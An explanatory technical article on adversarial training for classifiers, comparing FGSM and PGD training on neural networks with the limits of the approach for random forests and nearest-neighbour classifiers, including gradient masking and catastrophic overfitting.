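# Adversarial training against gradient-based attacks, and its limits for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers

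## Adversarial examples, gradients and the classifiers compared

Adversarial training is meant to make classifiers harder to fool. A classifier assigns labels to inputs, such as a digit to a scanned image, "spam" to an email, or "attack" or "normal" to a record of network traffic. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training adds such examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Researchers developed the method mostly on neural networks, and its usual form depends on the gradient, which shows how to change an input slightly to increase the classifier's error. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, both still widely used, have no useful gradient. Researchers have still applied adversarial training to them, with mixed results.

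Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few well-chosen words. They drew wide attention a decade later, after Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep image-recognition networks with changes too small to see.

### Loss, gradient and budget

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x whose true label is y. A common choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. It is 0.105 when that probability is 90% and 1.609 when it is 20%. Training a neural network involves repeatedly computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters (how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes) and using it to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss.

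An attacker can hold the model parameters θ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient shows which direction of change in each pixel or feature raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction, while the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

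The change to an input must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace an image of a 2 with an image of a 6. This limit is the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. Suppose an attacker adds 0.3 to one feature, subtracts 0.4 from another and leaves a third alone. The L0 norm is the number of altered features, 2. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 0.7. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, 0.5, and the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, 0.4.

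The choice of norm affects which changes an attack makes. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note that L0 favours changing a few features by any amount, while L-infinity favours small changes to all of them. L-infinity is poorly suited to data with only binary features. Any two different inputs are then exactly 1 apart, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, so a budget below 1 permits no valid change.

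The budget is one part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the labels or scores. Carlini and colleagues want defences tested in the white-box setting, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less. If a model is hard to attack directly, an attacker can instead attack a surrogate (a differentiable model that stands in for the target) and hope that the examples transfer.

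### What a robustness figure measures

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under every change within the budget. For all but small neural networks, it usually can't be measured exactly, because nobody can try every change. Researchers instead report accuracy under a particular attack, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack may find adversarial examples that this one missed.

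A model's measured accuracy can vary widely with the strength of the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a stronger set of attacks on more than 50 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, by more than 10% for 13 of the models. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack that supplied the training examples is especially risky, because the model may have adapted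 to little beyond that attack.

Some studies instead report a distance called the robustness radius. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) defines it as the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. If the radius at an input is 0.1, no attack with a smaller budget can change the label. When an attack finds an adversarial example, the radius is at most the distance to that example. Researchers can compute the radius exactly in reasonable time for single decision trees and one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, so experiments on these classifiers can settle questions that experiments on large networks mostly leave open.

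### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote down what adversarial training tries to achieve:

> minimise over θ: E [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a given input x, the attacker picks the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible within the budget. E is the average of this worst-case loss over the data, and the trainer picks the parameters θ that minimise it. Ordinary training is the special case in which δ is always zero. FGSM and PGD both approximately solve the inner maximisation over δ.

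In-loop adversarial training follows the formula closely. Each training step attacks the current batch of inputs using the current parameters, computes the parameter gradient of the loss at the altered inputs, and updates the model. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that this gradient gives a descent direction for the whole min-max expression. Real networks break the theorem's conditions because they are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already used FGSM for in-loop training. They used the loop to keep the adversarial examples up to date as the model changed.

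Most studies of other classifiers use a weaker method, one-off augmentation. They attack a trained model once, add the resulting adversarial examples to the training set with their true labels, and retrain. The method includes no check for new weak spots in the retrained model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tried it on a digit classifier that Google hosted. Before retraining, the classifier misclassified 84.5% of their adversarial examples. They retrained it with adversarial examples in the data, built a new surrogate by the same procedure, and attacked again. This time it misclassified 94.2%. Google had not disclosed the classifier's type, so the result can't be attributed to any one type, but it does show that a single round may give little protection.

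### How trees, forests and nearest neighbours work

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. The answers lead an input from the root to a leaf, which holds the prediction. To fit a tree, an algorithm searches for the feature and threshold that best separate the training labels under a chosen criterion, splits the data there, and repeats the search within each part. Standard algorithms do not revise earlier splits.

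A random forest combines many such trees. Each tree is trained on its own random resample of the training data, usually with a random subset of features available at each split. The forest adds up the trees' outputs and returns the label with the highest total.

Gradient-boosted trees also add up leaf values, but the trees are built one after another, each fitted to reduce the remaining error of the sum so far. XGBoost is a popular implementation. The "gradient" in the name is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's current predictions, which guides the choice of the next tree. It does not give an attacker a gradient with respect to the input.

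Fitting a k-nearest-neighbour classifier involves little more than storing the training set. To label a new input, the classifier finds the k stored points closest to it and returns their most common label.

Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers all divide the input space into regions and give one fixed output in each. Yang and colleagues work out the geometry of these regions. A tree with L leaves makes L boxes. One-nearest-neighbour makes one cell around each stored point, containing everything closer to that point than to any other. Each region of a forest is the overlap of one leaf from every tree, so T trees with L leaves each allow up to L^T regions. For 100 trees of 32 leaves, that is about 10^150. Most of these are empty in practice, but the count helps explain why an exact search for the nearest adversarial example gets slow.

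### A gradient of zero

For example, suppose a decision tree has one feature and one split. It gives label A a probability of 90% if the feature is below 0.50 and 20% otherwise. The input is 0.48, its true label is A, and an attacker can change it by at most 0.10.

The loss at 0.48 is 0.105. At 0.481 it is still 0.105, and at 0.479 too, so the gradient is zero. FGSM adds ε times the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero:

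> 0.48 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.48

The attack returns the input unchanged, and repeating it, as BIM does, changes nothing. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, here between 0.38 and 0.58. That point lies beyond the threshold two times in five, but by chance and not because of the gradient. Yet an adversarial example exists at 0.50, a fifth of the budget away from the input, where the loss jumps to 1.609.

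By comparison, a smooth model with its boundary in the same place, such as a logistic curve of steepness 20, gives A a probability of about 60% at 0.48, where the slope of its loss is about 8. FGSM moves the input to 0.58, where the probability of A is only 17%, so the attack succeeds.

Forests, boosted trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers behave like the one-split tree, but with more regions. The gradient is zero inside each region and undefined on the borders. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients, and classes it as an incomplete defence. Trees mask gradients without being designed to, and this is easy to mistake for robustness.

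Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested an XGBoost model that detects phishing URLs and averaged its accuracy over perturbation budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The average was 0.980 under ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time, compared with 0.981 with no attack. It was 0.362 under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

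Older evidence also suggests that tree ensembles are fragile. Kantchelian and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would change the label of each of 100 handwritten digits, for seven kinds of model. The random forest and the boosted trees needed the smallest changes in all four norms. The search was heuristic for the neural network and one other model, so it may have overstated their robustness, but the tree ensembles also needed smaller changes than models attacked with an exact solver.

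### Two obstacles, one for each side

Without a gradient, the usual way of solving the attacker's half of the min-max problem fails, but an attacker can instead use a surrogate model, random search, or a method that exploits the classifier's regions directly. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020), for instance, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh search over combinations of leaves. These alternatives are often slow. Kantchelian and colleagues turned the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, whose solver finds the nearest adversarial example exactly, but *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that one example can take up to an hour on a large model. At that rate, a single pass over the 11,876 training digits in Kantchelian's experiment would take about sixteen months.

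A better attack doesn't make the model easier to update. Training a neural network on an adversarial example slightly shifts parameters that all its predictions share, and the next attack targets the updated model. A tree's thresholds can't be adjusted this way, because moving one from 0.50 to 0.501 changes the training loss only if a training point lies in between. So one has to regrow the tree, and the new data may change which feature it splits on first, which can make the old adversarial examples irrelevant. Boosting is an intermediate case, because one can attack the current ensemble before adding each tree, but the earlier trees stay fixed.

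Adding adversarial examples to the training set can make a nearest-neighbour classifier less robust. For example, a classifier might store two points on a line, one of class A at 0.3 and one of class B at 0.7. Its predicted label changes at 0.5, so each point has a robustness radius of 0.2. An attacker with a budget just over 0.2 can move the A point to 0.501, which the classifier labels B, and the B point to 0.499, which it labels A. If both examples are added with their true labels, the stored points at 0.3, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.7 are labelled A, B, A and B. The predicted label now first changes just below 0.4, which roughly halves the radius at the original A point. Real data have more dimensions and more room between points, so experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

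Another option is to leave the adversarial examples out and change how trees choose their splits, as *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) does. The main experiments differ both in what supplied the training examples and in what then measured the result:

| Study | Classifier | Attack used for training | Attack used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Neural network | FGSM, in-loop | FGSM |
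| Mądry and colleagues | Neural networks | PGD, in-loop | FGSM, longer PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss, transfer |
| Yang and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, decision tree, random forest | Search over regions, one-off | Search over regions |
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Boosted trees | Fast L0 search, renewed for each new tree | Mixed-integer solver, four norms |
| Rajhans and Khawarev | Random forest, XGBoost | Square Attack, one-off | Square Attack, ZOO, a search that uses labels only |
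| *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* | Tree models | None; a robust rule for choosing splits | Attacks that need no gradient |

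## Training on single-step FGSM examples

FGSM requires the least computation of the four gradient attacks, because it needs only one gradient per input. This matters for in-loop training, which makes new adversarial examples at every step. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained deep networks on adversarial examples, but each example required a slow optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM partly to make the method practical, and their networks became much better at resisting FGSM. Later researchers found that a network can learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust, and much of the work on single-step training since 2020 has tried to prevent this.

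### From a linear approximation to a single step

Close to an input x, the loss is roughly linear in the change δ:

> L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every term is as large as possible. That means δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative:

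> δ = ε · sign(g)

Only the signs of the gradient matter. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a large gradient.

For example, a logistic model with weights (2, −1) and no constant term gives the input (0.5, 0.2), whose true class is 1, a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. This corresponds to a probability of 0.69 for class 1 and a loss of 0.371. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −(1 − 0.69) times the weights, or (−0.62, 0.31), and its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.3, FGSM moves the input to (0.2, 0.5). The score falls to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the probability to 0.475, so the model now misclassifies the input.

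The linear approximation gave the right direction for the perturbation but underestimated the resulting loss, predicting 0.650 when the actual loss is 0.744. In logistic regression the score is linear, so no other change within the budget lowers it further, and FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly. For a deep network, FGSM is only as good as the linear approximation.

The score fell by 0.9, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.3 × 3). That sum grows with more features, while the maximum change per feature stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why tiny changes can cause errors in models with many inputs. They trained a logistic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered digits to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

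For logistic regression, one can even do adversarial training without running an attack. If m is the score in favour of the true class, the worst case within the budget is m − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the training loss becomes

> log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

This resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights, except that it is inside the loss, so it fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin.

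### The first training procedure

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original input and the loss on its FGSM version:

> ½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

Each parameter update treats the perturbation as fixed. Ideally it would also account for how the perturbation changes with the parameters, but gradient descent can't do this because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists.

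On a small dataset, training on FGSM examples can also improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial training lowered the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. An adversarially trained network with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240 averaged 0.782% over five runs, with training stopped based on its error on adversarial validation examples. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and got 1.14%.

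The effect on adversarial examples was much bigger. At ε = 0.25, the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on two kinds of random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

FGSM examples made on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained network, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made on that network itself. This is odd because an attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The gap is small, but later work on larger networks found the same pattern with wider gaps.

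### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They trained Inception v3, a deep image-recognition network, on batches of 32 images, replacing 16 in each batch with adversarial versions. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified the altered images more accurately (between 86.2% and 88.7%) than the unaltered ones (76.6%).

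This happens because FGSM computes the gradient using the true label, so the perturbation depends on that label. In the logistic example, an input of class 1 is changed by (−0.3, +0.3) and an input of class 0 by (+0.3, −0.3), so the class can be identified from the change alone. The logistic model can't exploit this, because FGSM always moves its score the wrong way, but a deep network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the altered image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not.

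The remedy for label leaking is to keep the true label out of the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* did this by taking a single step towards the class that the network considers least likely. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unaltered images and, as expected, lower on altered ones, at 72.0% to 73.4%. The attack can also use the network's own prediction in place of the true label. The paper re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3, too few to stand out among the ordinary errors.

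Label leaking inflates the measured accuracy, but removing it doesn't make the network robust. A network trained on the least-likely-class attack kept 73.9% accuracy against that attack at a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its accuracy against the same attack applied in many small steps was 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of a network with no adversarial training.

### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why a network trained on single-step examples can resist single-step attacks but fail against multi-step ones. Single-step training replaces the maximum in the min-max formula with the loss at the one point the attack produces. This loss can fall because the network becomes robust, so that no point within the budget has a high loss. But it can also fall because the loss surface becomes so sharply curved around each input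 that the gradient there is a poor guide to where the loss is high. FGSM then produces a harmless point even though adversarial examples remain close by. The training loss is low in both cases, so the objective does not favour robustness.

They checked this on the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. A single step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found against an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% against the adversarially trained one. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss surface had not gone flat. The single step's direction had become worse, as the cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

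Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the network in ways that avoid the gradient at the input. With a maximum perturbation of 16/256, the usual single-step attack caused a 26.6% error rate, while single-step examples transferred from other networks caused about 36%. The error rate rose to 64.8% when they took a random step of half the maximum size, computed the gradient at the new point, and took a second step of the same size along the gradient's signs. Two gradient steps caused a 58.3% error rate, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step.

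Some of the protection was real, because transferred examples fooled an ordinary Inception v3 42% to 44% of the time, more often than they fooled the adversarially trained network. But most of the apparent gain came from a weaker attack. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were less effective even against undefended networks. Decision trees also lack a useful gradient by construction, but theirs is zero, whereas this network's gradient is nonzero and misleading.

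Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. Updating the current network can't weaken attacks computed on a different one. For each batch, the procedure picks at random whether to attack the current network or one of the fixed ones. The error rates for Inception v3, in per cent, were:

| Source of the adversarial examples in training | Unaltered images | Single step on the network itself | Worst transfer attack |
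|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| The network itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

The networks used to generate the transfer attacks were not used in training, so the gain in the last column does not come only from familiarity with particular source networks. A larger network trained in this way came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defences.

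Ensemble training gave little protection against white-box attacks. The random-step attack and iterative attacks fooled the ensemble-trained networks about as often as they fooled the network trained only on its own adversarial examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also begin suddenly during training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured a typical case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 using plain FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD, a stronger many-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so testing with FGSM alone would have hidden the failure.

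They also tracked gradient alignment, their term for the cosine similarity between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point within the budget. FGSM finds the worst case if the gradient is the same everywhere in the budget, which gives an alignment of 1. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse even in a tiny network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise, and when they set it to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

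In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for one of 2/255. The network had learned to give the right label at roughly the distance where its training examples lay, but it gave wrong labels at some shorter distances. PGD can stop at these closer errors, which a full FGSM step skips. Similarly, Kurakin and colleagues had noticed in 2016 that networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a random ε for each image.

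Other researchers describe the collapse in terms of what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups it with backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to react to a planted trigger pattern. This fits well with label leaking, where the perturbation reveals the correct label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network loses almost all the features that several classes share. These two accounts are compatible with each other and with the distorted loss surface.

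### Random starts and their limits

Wong and colleagues found a cheap repair. They start each perturbation at a random point within the budget, take one FGSM step of 1.25ε from there, and clip the result back to the budget. As a safeguard, they also run a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. These are their results on CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

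| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
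| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Early stopping alone recovers much of the robustness, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about 15 points because training ends too soon. With the random start and the tuned step, a run of 15 epochs reached 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. On ImageNet, with ε = 2/255, training took 12 hours and reached 43% accuracy under PGD. Each epoch takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. The rest of the speed came from a learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also work for other methods.

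Wong and colleagues concluded that their method was as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but in the table above, PGD training with the same speed-ups is 4.6 points better and takes five to six times as long. The robustness from FGSM training seems real. For small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, an exact solver proved 96.8% of test digits safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

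One explanation for why a random start helps FGSM training is that it makes the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training but forcing every pixel to change by exactly ε, up or down. This removed the intermediate values that a random start was supposed to add, yet accuracy against PGD attacks was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training.

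They argued instead that random starts help because they shorten the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a step of length a, the root-mean-square change per pixel after clipping is

> √(ε²/3 + a²/2 − a³/(6ε))

For a = 1.25ε this comes to 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. For a = 2ε it is ε, because such a long step always ends at a corner. This setting collapsed to 0.00% in the table. They then trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a full 8/255 step.

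If the random start works mainly by shortening the step, it should fail once the budget is large enough. In CIFAR10 experiments, it raised the largest budget at which single-step training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. With early stopping, the random-start method still fell well short of ten-step PGD training at larger budgets, reaching 22.24% accuracy at 16/255 compared with 30.65%.

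Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a different fix, GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255. But it requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and removed much of the speed advantage.

### How far single-step training gets now

Researchers have since proposed many cheaper repairs, and Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty fast methods under one protocol. Each method trained the same kind of network for 100 epochs with three random seeds. The main test was AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein had used to re-examine published defences. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, later used the same protocol for a new method. These are accuracies under AutoAttack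 with ε = 8/255, on CIFAR-10 and two harder image sets:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

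Plain FGSM scores above 0% here because the protocol uses a form of early stopping, keeping the version of each network that did best against PGD on validation images. LIET, a 2025 method, removes label information during training. It comes within half a percentage point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 and takes well under half the time.

Reliability is a bigger problem than average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between seeds was 5.3 points for the random-start method and 25.3 points for another method, ELLE. NuAT, the best published single-step method on CIFAR-10 with 50.10%, reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100.

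To get early warning of this collapse, Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradient used to build the attack with the input gradient at the attacked point. Training computes nearly all of the second gradient anyway, so the comparison adds little computation. In their example, the similarity began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Their method, SORA, uses a related measure to set the step length, allowing long random steps while the loss is nearly linear and shortening them as it becomes curved. They report that this prevents collapse across datasets and architectures with the same settings throughout.

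Pan saved a network's weights every 25 batches and found that its robustness collapsed in only 75 batches. In a coarser recording, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, so it does little to push the optimiser back toward the robust weights.

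To counter collapse, Pan's method measures accuracy under PGD on validation images after each epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying training procedure also penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images. Resets reduced the number of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from two of four to none of four. The timing of the reset matters a lot, since on one seed a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and the run ended at 7.94%.

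Pan calculates that, with only four runs, the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%. Resets also can't restore robustness in plain FGSM training, because the running average loses its robustness there too. No resets occurred on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the gains there come from the underlying procedure, which Pan tuned separately for each dataset. All the results in the table are for a budget of 8/255, where random starts alone often work, so they are weak evidence about the larger budgets at which random starts failed.

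## Training on iterative BIM and PGD examples

BIM and PGD recompute the gradient after each small step, so they can find high-loss inputs that a single FGSM step misses when the loss surface curves. PGD-trained networks were the first to keep much of their accuracy under strong white-box attacks, and the most robust image classifiers still use some form of PGD training.

### The two attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM. It starts at the original input x and repeats one update:

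> x₀ = x
>
> xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss at the current point xₜ, and α is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping moves it back to the limit. Clipping also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255.

PGD, in the version that Mądry and colleagues use, has almost the same form:

> x₀ = a random point within the budget
>
> xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

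The projection Π replaces a point outside the budget with the closest point inside it. Under an L-infinity budget, this is the same as clipping each feature, so BIM and PGD differ only in where they start. Under an L2 budget, projection and clipping can give different results. For example, if the budget is 0.5 and the change has grown to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, projection shrinks it to (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Clipping each feature at 0.5 would give (0.5, 0.5), whose length of 0.71 is still over the budget.

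Because PGD starts each run from a random point, an attacker can also run it several times and keep the result with the highest loss, whereas BIM gives the same result every time.

A small example shows what the random start adds. Suppose an input has two features, the budget is 0.5 for each, and the loss after changes a and b is

> L(a, b) = 3 + a + b − 6ab

At the original input the loss is 3 and both parts of the gradient are positive. FGSM therefore moves to (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the loss to 2.5. BIM with steps of 0.1 moves to (0.1, 0.1) and then (0.2, 0.2), where both gradient signs flip, so it alternates between those two points with a loss of about 3.15. PGD from a random start at (0.1, −0.2) takes five steps to reach (0.5, −0.5), where the loss is 4.5, the highest within the budget. But from a start at (0.02, 0.04) it gets stuck in the same way as BIM, so one run of PGD isn't always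 enough to find the highest loss.

The number of steps times the step size has to be large enough to reach the edge of the budget. An attack with ε = 0.3 that takes ten steps of 0.01 can move each feature by at most 0.1 from its starting point, so much of the budget goes untested and the model looks more robust than it is. This mistake is easy to make on tabular data, where a sensible step size depends on how the features are scaled. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8. From a random start, the far edge can be up to 2ε away.

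Even with enough steps, an attack may stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many points far apart from each other, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD.

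### Updating the model at the worst case

Once PGD has found a perturbation, the trainer has to change the parameters θ so as to lower the worst-case loss. This is less obvious than it looks, because the worst perturbation itself moves when θ changes. Danskin's theorem says that the trainer can ignore this movement. If δ* is the only perturbation that maximises the loss, and the loss is smooth in θ, then

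> gradient of the worst-case loss = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed

Since δ* is already the attacker's best choice, shifting it slightly in response to a tiny change in θ gains the attacker almost nothing.

Each condition can fail. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, create kinks where the loss is not smooth in θ. Mądry and colleagues dismiss this problem because training will almost never land exactly on one.

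A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* disproves this with a counterexample. In a simple case, the model has one parameter θ, the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ plus a constant. The worst-case loss is |θ| plus the constant, which is lowest at θ = 0, where all perturbations tie. If the attack returns δ = 1 there, the gradient is 1, and gradient descent lowers θ to, say, −0.1. The worst perturbation is then δ = −1, and the worst-case loss has risen by 0.1. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, since any step away from zero raises the worst-case loss.

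In the same toy model, the worst perturbation at θ = 1 is δ = 1. If a weak attack misses this maximum and returns δ = 0, the gradient with respect to θ is zero and the parameter doesn't move. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of this kind of stall. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is still the true maximum over some smaller part of the budget, so the update makes progress against the example that PGD did find. For deep networks, Danskin's theorem is therefore more a motivation for PGD training than a guarantee, and the case for the method rests on experiments.

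### The training loop and its cost

For each batch of training images, in-loop PGD training does the following:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
2. Run the network forward and backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Take a step of size α along its signs and project back into the budget. Repeat this K times.
3. Run the network forward and backward once more on the final images, this time to get the gradient with respect to the parameters, and update them.

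This loop needs K + 1 forward passes and K + 1 backward passes per batch, while ordinary training needs one of each. Mądry and colleagues use no restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

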